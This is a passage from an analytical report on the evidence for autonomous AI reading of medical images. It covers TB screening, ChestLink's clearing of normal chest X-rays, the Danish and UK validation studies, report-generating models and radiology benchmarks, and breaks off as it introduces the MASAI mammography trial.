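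A clinic without a radiologist may still have other ways to get X-rays read. A general practitioner may already be reading them, and some clinics with an internet connection good enough for online software could send images to a radiologist elsewhere. That would be slower and probably more expensive, but a programme should compare the software with it before claiming that nobody else could read the images.

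Suppliers are starting to offer more than TB detection. The agreements CHAI announced in July 2026 include prices for detecting enlarged hearts, lung cancer and silicosis, a disease caused by inhaling silica dust. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one system for TB and another for abnormalities of any kind in 1,978 adults at three sites where TB and HIV were common. WHO's approval covers only TB. Each added disease needs its own evidence, and software that declares an X-ray free of any abnormality faces a much harder test, which the next section discusses.

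### Hospitals with radiologists

WHO does not restrict the recommendation to places without radiologists. It applies wherever WHO advises TB screening, which includes prisons, people in close contact with a TB patient and people who have worked with silica dust. A prison service in a wealthy country could use one of the approved products to screen new inmates and still follow the guidance. It would need to set the threshold on its own population and give a sputum test to everyone the software flags. It should also compare the software with its current radiologists, because replacing them would lose whatever else they find on the X-rays.

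In ordinary hospital work, a doctor who orders a chest X-ray for a smoker with a cough wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, cancer or heart failure, and may send the patient home if the report is normal. Accuracy in detecting TB is little evidence that software can safely write that report. No single laboratory test can check the report, because each possible disease needs a different test.

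Katz's plan for mammography is closer to the TB case in one respect, because breast screening also looks for a single disease and offers further tests to anyone with a suspicious result. But New York already has radiologists reading mammograms, so any cancers the AI missed would have to be compared with what those radiologists would have found. A margin of 10 or 20 percentage points would be far too wide for that comparison.

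## Clearing normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

TB software looks for one disease, but ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does rule-out for patients who could have almost any chest disease. When the software is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal, it issues the final report and no radiologist reads the film. It leaves every other film to the hospital's radiologists, who will find many of those normal too.

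In 2022 ChestLink became the first product to receive a CE mark for reading medical images autonomously. It is certified in class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, in April 2026.

### What Oxipit claims

According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the software had processed more than 500,000 films before certification, in pilots where people checked its reports. Gediminas Peksys, then the chief executive, said that a sensitivity of 99% had meant "zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot sites. If a fifth of the films were abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% would leave about 1,000 abnormal films labelled normal, and his claim would be true only if none of the missed abnormalities were clinically relevant. An outsider can't check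 this because the announcement doesn't include the number of misses or explain who decided which errors were relevant.

Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* sets out three steps for a new hospital. First, the company runs the software on stored films to see what share it could clear. Hospital and Oxipit staff then check the software's reports on new films. The software reports alone only after those checks. These steps test it on the hospital's own machines and patients, which the trouble in Grampian suggests is necessary. But a short supervised period may include few examples of rare diseases.

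The clearest account of ChestLink working without a radiologist is an Oxipit case study of Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania. The clinic uses ChestLink for occupational health checks, where most people are healthy, and the software clears about 80% of those X-rays. Antanas Pempe, who heads the radiology department, says the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. But payment rules still require radiologists to sign all reports, so a radiologist apparently signs afterwards. The case study includes no figures on missed disease.

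Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried ChestLink on about 20,000 films. According to another Oxipit case study, ChestLink could have cleared 15–20% of them, at a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital has not let ChestLink report alone, because a physician must validate a diagnosis before the patient or the referring doctor receives it.

Oxipit has said that ChestLink can automate up to 30% of a hospital's daily X-ray work. In an article on the company's website, Erik Ranschaert, a visiting professor at Ghent University, puts the figure at 20–40% for general hospitals, based on his experience with European hospitals. The first independent study of ChestLink found a much smaller saving.

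### Two Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on stored chest X-rays from 1,529 adults. The X-rays came from emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements. The team also compared the software with the reports radiologists had written at the time.

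| Sensitivity for | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical abnormalities | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

The software reached this sensitivity by clearing few films. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 28%. Those were only 7.8% of all films, because most patients had abnormal films. Among outpatients, that share was 11.6%. The software also cleared 10 abnormal films, so about 1 in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal.

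Only one of those 10 films showed a critical abnormality, and the original report had also described it as normal. The patient was a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. His pneumonia was barely visible on the X-ray but clear on a CT scan five hours later.

The comparison for "any abnormality" probably overstates the software's advantage, because Plesner and colleagues counted minor and long-standing changes as abnormal. A radiologist who sees a harmless old scar may reasonably leave it out of the report. The gap of about six percentage points for critical abnormalities is more meaningful.

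Despite that gap, a hospital wouldn't necessarily find more disease by using the software for rule-out. Radiologists would still read every film the software didn't clear, and they would presumably still miss what they miss now. Suppose 1,000 films are abnormal and radiologists alone would report 723 of them. If the software wrongly clears 9, the hospital will report between 714 and 723. The number can rise above 723 only if radiologists use the saved time to read more carefully, or look harder at a film because the software didn't clear it.

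*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared the severity of software and human misses. The team used X-rays taken of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The first study's X-rays date from the same month, so the two studies probably share many patients. The software was different, apparently a product of Harrison.ai, which lists the study among its evidence. The team used it outside its approved purpose.

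Two chest radiologists labelled 730 films "unremarkable", a category that allowed some minor findings, and the other 1,231 "remarkable". The team then calculated what share of the unremarkable films the software could clear at different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared, of 730 | Remarkable films missed, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 |
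| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable films but adds about 11 misses, or 15 films for each extra miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses, or between three and four films for each. The second step would therefore save a hospital much less time for each extra miss.

The team also set the software's sensitivity to match that of the original reports, 87.2%. Each then missed findings on 158 films, and a chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the report.

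| Grade of missed finding | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The software made nearly twice as many critical misses, and this was the only statistically significant difference of the three. If the study had compared only sensitivity, the software and the radiologists would have appeared equally good. A likely reason for the difference, which Plesner gives in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, is that radiologists consider the patient's symptoms and history when reading a film, and the software doesn't. In one case, a radiologist noticed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining and sent the woman for CT. The software missed the tumour at the 98.0% setting but caught it at 99.0%.

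When its sensitivity was set to 95.4% or higher, the software made no more critical misses than the radiologists had. A hospital would therefore need software considerably more sensitive than its radiologists just to keep critical misses at the same level. Plesner and colleagues chose these settings on the same films they used to test them, and they want a prospective study to confirm the results.

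### What happens to 10,000 films

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for using such AI in the United Kingdom. It reports sensitivities above 99%, with specificities from 28% to 67%. That range comes from only two studies, the first Danish one and one from Singapore.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 films, half of them abnormal, and the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 28%. It clears 1,400 of the 5,000 normal films and 50 of the 5,000 abnormal ones, so 3.4% of the 1,450 films that radiologists no longer read are abnormal. In general, if *p* is the share of films that are abnormal, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of cleared films that are abnormal is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

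The same software gives very different results in other places.

| Films that are abnormal | Specificity | Films cleared, of 10,000 | Abnormal films among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the first Danish study | 28% | 856 | 72 (8.4%) |
| 50% | 28% | 1,450 | 50 (3.4%) |
| 50% | 67% | 3,400 | 50 (1.5%) |
| 5%, as in a clinic for routine check-ups | 28% | 2,665 | 5 (0.2%) |
| 5%, as in a clinic for routine check-ups | 67% | 6,370 | 5 (0.1%) |

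The check-up clinic is the best place for rule-out. At a specificity of 28%, one in 533 films cleared there would be abnormal, compared with one in 29 at the hospital where half of all films are abnormal. This helps explain why the Lithuanian clinic started with occupational checks. But the table's figures hold only if sensitivity stays at 99%, and abnormalities in apparently healthy people may be smaller and harder to see.

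Where few people are ill, even poor software can have a low error rate among the films it clears. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and reconstructed counts missing from the original papers. In the United Arab Emirates, software cleared about 936,000 of 1.3 million films from a visa screening programme, and roughly 1 in 1,250 of the cleared films was abnormal. In an Indian study of about a million films, the figure was 1 in 1,000. The rates were similar, but the software in the Emirates found 96.2% of the abnormal films and the software in India only 66.7%.

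Radiologists would also read a higher proportion of abnormal films. In the hospital where half of the films are abnormal, a specificity of 67% would leave 6,600 films to read, three-quarters of them abnormal. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who seldom see a normal film will become less sure of what one looks like, and that a list of difficult cases will tire them. Trainees would also see fewer normal films. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some of the normal films anyway, which would use up part of the time saved.

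### Larger and prospective studies

A much larger test of ChestLink gave similar results to the first Danish one. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a conference presentation in which a team from University Hospital Birmingham compared the software with 82,761 clinical reports. Clinicians had called 37,048 of the films normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of those. It also cleared 426 films that clinicians had called abnormal. If all the remaining films were abnormal, its sensitivity was 99.1%, the same as in Denmark.

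That is an encouraging sign that the software's accuracy carries over to another country. The Birmingham team judged only 15 of the 426 disagreements clinically significant, or about one for every 680 films cleared. But the team used the clinicians' reports, sorted by a language-processing program, as its reference standard, so it could not count disease that both the clinician and the software missed.

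Neither study was prospective, and only two of the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed were. One of those two covered 20,944 films at a general hospital in Singapore. By the review's counts, the software cleared 5,989 films, of which 299 (5.0%) were abnormal. This gives a sensitivity of 97.6%, lower than the 99% that Nash and colleagues report for the same study. At 99%, the software would have missed about 127 abnormal films instead of 299. The sensitivities may differ because the two groups counted different films as abnormal. The software sorted films into normal, non-urgent and urgent, and Vasilev and colleagues counted both non-urgent and urgent films as abnormal.

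The team that wrote the review also ran the other prospective study, in Moscow. It covered 575,549 films from preventive check-ups. The software cleared 54.8% as normal, and only about 1 in 1,100 of those was abnormal, which would be an excellent result.

The rest of the Moscow figures are hard to believe. The review reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. It also classes 45% of the films as abnormal, although the same paper says that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. The researchers most likely counted as abnormal every film the software didn't clear. If so, the 100% specificity is meaningless and the 99.9% sensitivity is too high. With 290 missed films, the true sensitivity would be about 99% if 5% of the films were abnormal, and about 95% if 1% were.

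In their review, Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical practice. Their summary figures are less convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for average specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7%. They also report that the software in the first Danish study cleared 28% of films, but it cleared 28% of normal films and only 8.5% of all films.

### What counts as normal

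A report of "no abnormality" is right only if the lungs, heart, ribs, large vessels and everything else on the film are free of disease. No laboratory test can confirm that, so most of these studies relied on the opinion of radiologists, who often disagree. Oxipit cites this disagreement as one reason ChestLink reports only films that any radiologist would call normal.

Radiologists don't agree on what counts as a normal film either. Nash and colleagues point out that the lungs of an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may look normal for that patient but very different from a healthy young person's. On films taken after an operation, the software would have to tell expected changes from dangerous ones. A strict definition that excludes every old scar leaves few films to clear, while a looser one saves more work but requires someone to decide which findings are safe to ignore.

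A Dutch study shows how much this choice affects the apparent error rate. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, one of the products in WHO's TB evaluations, on 1,670 films from two hospitals. Three chest radiologists graded each film as normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent or critical. With a cautious threshold, the software cleared 314 films.

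| What counts as an error | Errors among the 314 cleared films |
|---|---|
| Any finding, including a medical device or a calcified aorta | 60 (19%) |
| Clinically relevant or worse | 15 (4.8%) |
| Urgent or critical | 4 (1.3%) |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these error rates, so a hospital needs to know which definition of error the company used. The results also depend on the threshold. At the maker's default setting, which is meant for finding disease, the software cleared 753 films, including 28 with urgent findings. It missed no critical findings at either setting, but there were only 19.

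The software's AUC was 0.93 at one hospital and 0.91 at the other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Schalekamp and colleagues estimate that the cautious threshold would spare radiologists from reading 15% of chest films. They expect it to save a smaller share of radiologists' time, because normal films are quick to read.

A patient with a normal X-ray can also still be ill. Oxipit says ChestLink gives patients "a clean bill of health", but an X-ray can't establish that, as the case of the Danish man with pneumonia shows. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one. An automatic report that only describes the X-ray leaves that decision to the referring doctor, who may take "normal" as reassurance.

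### Rare findings

A sensitivity of 99% for "any abnormality" is an average over dozens of findings, so it mostly reflects the common ones. Suppose 5,000 films are abnormal and 50 of them show a rare kind of tumour. If the software catches 4,925 of the other 4,950 but only 25 of the 50 tumours, its overall sensitivity is still 99%. Researchers call it hidden stratification when a good average conceals poor performance on a subtype that nobody has counted separately. The chest-tube shortcut can have the same effect.

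Studies of one or two thousand films are too small to rule this out. If 1% of the 1,100 abnormal films in the first Danish study had shown such a tumour, there would have been 11. Even if the software had caught all 11, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have extended down to about 72%.

The software missed four urgent findings in the Dutch study. One was a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists considered urgent and a CT scan confirmed. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that Lunit's software, which scores ten kinds of abnormality, missed the mass because it checks only the upper part of the central chest for widening. They note that the maker didn't design the software to identify normal films. Only two of the three radiologists had called each of the other three findings urgent.

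A longer list of findings should help. The software in the second Danish study scored 85 findings, but at every threshold it still missed one woman's broken rib, which the original report had also missed. Developers could also collect old films of each rare but dangerous finding and publish the software's sensitivity to each. These films wouldn't match a clinic's usual mix of patients, but they would reveal weaknesses that are hidden in an average.

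### Where the law allows it

British law currently prohibits ChestLink from reporting alone, according to Nash and colleagues. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of each report. They also define reporting as evaluating what the image means for the patient, which software may be unable to do from the image alone. Data-protection law also lets people opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a hospital would need a second route for patients who want a human reader.

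Nash and colleagues would like regulators, patients and professional bodies, including the Royal College of Radiologists, to agree on safety standards that could justify changing the radiation rules. They propose that software should at least meet the College's standards for people who report chest X-rays, and that radiologists should check a random sample of the X-rays it clears. They also want the law to settle who is responsible for a mistake when no clinician has looked at the image. They cite a College survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

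In the EU, the CE mark allows a company to sell its software, but national rules still affect how hospitals can use it. The Dutch requirement for a physician's validation and the Lithuanian payment rules limit the practical effect of ChestLink's certificate. Ranschaert observes that only some countries have their own rules for autonomous AI.

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA objected to autonomous reading in 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging. Ridley reports that the two societies saw no accepted criteria for showing that such software works across hospitals, and no way to ensure that it keeps working over time. They also wanted the software to use the patient's context and notice secondary findings, as a physician does. They asked the FDA to wait until radiologist-supervised AI was widely used and had a documented safety record. They suggested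 that, in the meantime, software could work autonomously on a different task, such as measuring emphysema or weak bones on scans ordered for other reasons.

The ACR's 2025 advice on monitoring AI still depends on checking the software against a radiologist's report. The FDA continues to authorise chest X-ray software as an aid. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product cleared in September 2026 that detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. Sectra says it plans to seek FDA clearance for some of its AI applications but does not specify whether they include ChestLink.

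The evidence since 2020 addresses part of the societies' objection. ChestLink's similar results in Denmark and Birmingham suggest that at least one product can keep its accuracy in a second country. The societies' concern about performance over time is harder to dismiss, because the Danish films all came from a single month. That is too short to show what happens to accuracy when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines or begins to see different patients.

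## AI models that write the whole radiology report

To remove radiologists from chest radiography altogether, software would also have to report on the films ChestLink leaves to them, including all those that show disease. That is a much larger job than spotting one disease or recognising a normal film.

Suppose a woman who had breast cancer five years ago has a fever, and her doctor orders a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia. The radiologist sees no pneumonia but notices a 12 mm spot in the right lung that was 8 mm across on last year's film. The radiologist reports both findings and adds that the spot may be a tumour that has spread from the breast and that the woman needs a CT scan. A pneumonia detector would have correctly found no pneumonia but missed the spot. To write that report, the radiologist had to look for more than pneumonia, compare two films, know the woman's history and judge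 how sure to be.

Most radiology software on sale detects one finding or a fixed list of them. Report-writing models are usually vision-language models, which learn from images paired with radiologists' reports and generate text about new images. They have no fixed list, so in principle they can describe anything that appeared in their training reports. But if a model's report doesn't mention the ribs, the doctor can't tell whether the model found them intact or never assessed them.

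### A list of 146 findings

Developers can widen a model's coverage by adding to the list of findings it checks for. *RADAR*, which appeared in *Science* in September 2026, describes a model that checks contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen for 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. The model flags findings for a radiologist and doesn't write reports. According to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), its average AUC was 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. In a reading test, it was more accurate than 23 of 26 radiologists.

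The small fall at outside centres is encouraging. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* describes similarly steady results for Merlin, the abdominal CT model, on more than 44,000 outside scans. But the RADAR tests at each outside centre covered only 68 to 136 of the findings, not the whole list. The average AUC could also hide poor results, as with rare findings on chest X-rays. It would still be 0.913 if ten findings had an AUC of only 0.68 and the rest had 0.93.

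False alarms also become more likely as software checks for more findings. Suppose it checks a healthy person's scan for 146 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each. If the errors were independent, the chance of no false alarm would be 0.99¹⁴⁶, or about 23%, so 77% of healthy people would have at least one. Keeping that figure to 10% would require a specificity of about 99.93% for each finding. Errors on real scans tend to occur together, so fewer people would have a false alarm than this calculation suggests, but a threshold that suits a single-finding detector may still be far too loose for software that reads scans without a radiologist.

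### Drafts that radiologists edit

Researchers have tested report-writing models prospectively, but with radiologists correcting the text. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Janus-Pro-CXR, a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without the model's drafts. For each patient, one junior radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital released a final one.

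Five experienced radiologists gave the AI-assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for the unassisted ones. The average time per report fell from 148 to 121 seconds. When the five raters compared the model's unedited drafts with the unassisted juniors' reports, a majority preferred the draft for only 30.4% of patients. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model can't replace radiologists at this stage.

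The main trial also excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays, so it didn't test whether the model could detect that a spot had grown. In a separate test on 50 stored cases with earlier X-rays, the model's reports scored 3.19 out of 5.

Juniors who used the drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those who didn't, a difference of about 48 people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. That is an improvement only if the patients had pneumonia, which the study can't establish because its reference standard was the final report, which the senior radiologist signed after seeing the juniors' versions. If a junior accepted a false diagnosis of pneumonia from a draft and the senior then accepted it too, it would count as correct.

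A larger American study found a similar saving in time. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists in a 12-hospital system wrote from AI drafts. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and reviewers who compared 400 of these reports with 400 earlier ones found no change in accuracy. But the radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The median number of words they changed, added or deleted was 31% of the draft's length for chest films and 63% for other films. Many of those edits were probably stylistic, but the accuracy of the final reports doesn't show how accurate the drafts were before radiologists edited them.

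One part of the study does give some idea of that. A system running in the background used the drafts to flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung and can make it collapse. Among 97,651 films, radiologists reported 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent flag. The system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 85%. For the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so they were hard cases. A radiologist editing the draft can correct such an error before the report reaches the treating doctor.

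### Reports that nobody has edited

To judge unedited reports, researchers often ask radiologists whether they would accept them. Lee, Youn and colleagues (2025) did this in *CXR-LLaVA*, using a model of that name and 50 chest films from an Indiana collection. Three radiologists accepted 72.7% of the model's reports and 84.0% of the original reports by other radiologists, unchanged or with minor edits. Acceptance is a matter of opinion, since the raters rejected the other 16% of the radiologists' reports or wanted major changes to them.

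A model can also have a high acceptance rate while missing a dangerous disease. On the full Indiana collection, CXR-LLaVA's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 7%. Lee and colleagues counted only reports that gave a definite answer, so in the other 93% of cases the model had written that there was no pneumothorax. Few films show a pneumothorax, so these misses hardly affect the acceptance rate. If 1 film in 100 shows one, missing them all lowers the rate by at most one percentage point.

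The acceptance rate also depends on the mix of normal and abnormal films. Lee and colleagues picked 25 of each, which is not the mix found in a hospital. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of a model's reports on normal films and 55% of those on abnormal ones. The overall acceptance rate would be 72.5% on an evenly split set, 86.5% in a clinic where a tenth of films are abnormal, and about 67% in an emergency department where two-thirds are.

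In a much larger study, raters accepted an AI model's reports almost as often as radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, gives acceptance rates of 70.5% for the AI reports and 73.3% for the radiologists', based on 8,580 ratings of each. The raters found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists', and false ones in 11.3% and 9.7%. Several ratings could be of the same film, so the comparison is less precise than one based on 8,580 independent cases.

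One model has since outperformed the radiologists. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used films from 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul who all had a CT scan the same day. Three chest radiologists rated the original report and five AI reports for every film, without knowing which was which.

| Report written by | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Serious, unacceptable error | Statement with no basis in the film | Clear language |
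|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 84.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 74.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 71.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 63.7% | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 41.1% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead's result is the best evidence so far that software can write an acceptable chest X-ray report on its own. But it comes from one hospital, and at least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The human reports used for comparison were also a weaker benchmark than they sound. Until March 2024, trainees wrote most of the hospital's reports, and the median radiologist's report was five words long. A rater who wants a full description may mark down a five-word report even if it told the emergency doctor enough. Lim and colleagues also excluded 19 patients whose reports compared the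 X-ray with an earlier one.

The raters judged the reports against the X-ray rather than the CT scan, so a report could be rated acceptable and still miss disease that the CT showed. Lim and colleagues separately checked 15 findings against the CT scans, and the models' sensitivity for the common ones varied widely.

Lingshu had the most serious errors of the five models but was among the clearest writers, so a doctor can't judge a report's accuracy from how well it reads. Automated scores that compare a model's wording with a radiologist's can also be misleading. If the radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax. Heart size is normal" and the model wrote "There is a pneumothorax. Heart size is normal," seven of the model's eight words would match, but the diagnosis would be wrong. "Lungs fully expanded, cardiac silhouette unremarkable" would be a far better report, but it shares no words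 with the radiologist's.

Newer scoring programs extract the findings from each report and compare those instead. This is an improvement, but the program Lee and colleagues used doesn't check the location or number of findings, so a report that put fluid around the wrong lung could still get a perfect score.

Results for chest X-rays may not carry over to other modalities. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a radiologist and two trainees rated reports on MRI scans of the lower spine without knowing who had written them. All three scored the radiologists' reports higher than the AI reports on both findings and conclusions.

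### General-purpose models on difficult cases

Doctors and patients also show medical images to general-purpose chatbots, which have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases from several modalities. In September 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November, and that it averaged 57% over three runs when given more time to reason.

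The same laboratory has replaced that test with RadLE 2.0, a 200-case test that is harder to guess on. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives results for 16 models from mid-2026. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis and its confidence in it, or answers "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

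Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, almost level with the radiologists, but not the highest score. The scoring rule deducted points for confident wrong answers but not for "I don't know", so a more accurate model can score lower. Suppose each case is worth 10 points and a model answers all 200 with full confidence, getting 120 right and 80 wrong. It scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 40 of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to leave to a radiologist.

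Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) reported a more specific fault, that models "stop reading an image at the first finding". They tested seven leading models on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. Human readers make this mistake too, but it is especially serious in software that has to cover every disease. The set is small, and Sharma and colleagues have an interest in showing that the test is needed, because they invite AI companies to test their models on cases the team has held back.

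Experts chose the cases in these tests for their difficulty. The tests are good for comparing models, but they can't show how often a model would miss ordinary pneumonia or report disease in a healthy person.

Companies that build specialist models claim to be well ahead of the chatbots. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the company's model had a median score of 86.5 on a British qualifying exam for radiologists, where the pass mark averaged 73.2, and that no other model the company tested passed. The company ran the exam itself and acknowledges in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that the model has had no outside scrutiny. It cites an independent study of 212 chest films in which radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of reports by its previous model, compared with 16% to 57% for three other AI systems. The company still presents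 the new model as a tool for drafting reports that a radiologist reviews and signs.

### The debate over chest X-rays

Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a debate between two University of Pennsylvania radiologists at the RSNA meeting in December 2025. Saurabh Jha argued for autonomous reading, comparing a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a single piece of data that no pathologist checks by hand. For portable films, he would have software report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax. Radiologists would move to quality control.

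Researchers could test every item on Jha's short list. But a blood count measures what the doctor asked for, while a chest film may show a tumour nobody was looking for. Several of the models above are also weak or untested on his three items. CXR-LLaVA doesn't mention tubes, because its developers removed references to them from the training reports, and it misses nearly every pneumothorax. The main trial of Janus-Pro-CXR excluded patients with earlier films, which a reader needs in order to tell whether the lungs have improved. A commenter at the debate added that hospitals now use an enormous variety of tubes and devices, and that software would have to learn the correct position and possible complications of each.

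Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to work alone, citing a chest X-ray report that described an artificial hip. He added that autonomous reading would need continuous monitoring for drift, which doesn't yet exist. The trouble in Grampian suggests he is right to worry. He accepts autonomous software for TB screening in places with few radiologists and for identifying normal films. Jha and Gefter would therefore both let software work alone on narrow tasks, and disagree mainly about whether reading a routine chest X-ray is a narrow task.

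Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, sided with neither. She said that autonomous reading could become a reality once models stop hallucinating, perform consistently across all findings and have a clear legal framework. She defines a hallucination as a statement about something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan it was not given. In a study of hers, up to 20% of AI reports contained one, but she expected a solution "very soon". AIRead's rate of 0.3% six months later suggests that she may be right. Reports free of hallucinations could still contain other errors, however, such as a pneumothorax that the current film does not show.

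### Testing a claim to cover everything

A company that claims its software can read a whole modality should start with a fixed list of the findings the software reports. It should then publish the sensitivity and specificity for each finding, measured at the threshold hospitals will use and at centres that supplied no training data. Report-writing models need this list as much as detectors do, because without it nobody can tell which diseases a test left out. Rare findings make this testing expensive, as the section on the EDITH trial explains.

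No list of findings will be complete, so researchers also need to test the software on findings outside the list. They could collect images that show unlisted diseases and count how often the software refers them to a radiologist and how often it calls them normal. They should include images with two unrelated diseases, one obvious and one subtle, because a model that stops at the first finding would still do well on images with only one.

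The referral system also needs testing. Gefter proposes that software should report findings with high confidence scores and refer the rest to a radiologist, which works only if the scores predict its mistakes well. Suppose software would make 40 serious errors in 1,000 films and refers the 300 with the lowest scores. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, about 12 of the errors will be among those 300, and the other 28 will go out in reports that no radiologist has checked. If the scores predict errors well, radiologists would still read 300 films, but those might include 36 of the errors, leaving only 4 unchecked. To find out how well the scores predict errors, a hospital would need CT scans, follow-up or expert review for a large sample of the 700 films that the software did not refer.

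## Two breast-screening trials that reduced human reading

Breast-screening studies can include the follow-up that most chest X-ray studies lack, because cancer registries record which women are diagnosed later. Two recent trials used Transpara version 1.7, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, to reduce the number of mammograms that radiologists read. MASAI, in Sweden, removed the second reader for most women. AITIC, in Córdoba, Spain, tested removing both readers for the women with the lowest Transpara scores.

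### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial, described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either standard double reading or reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

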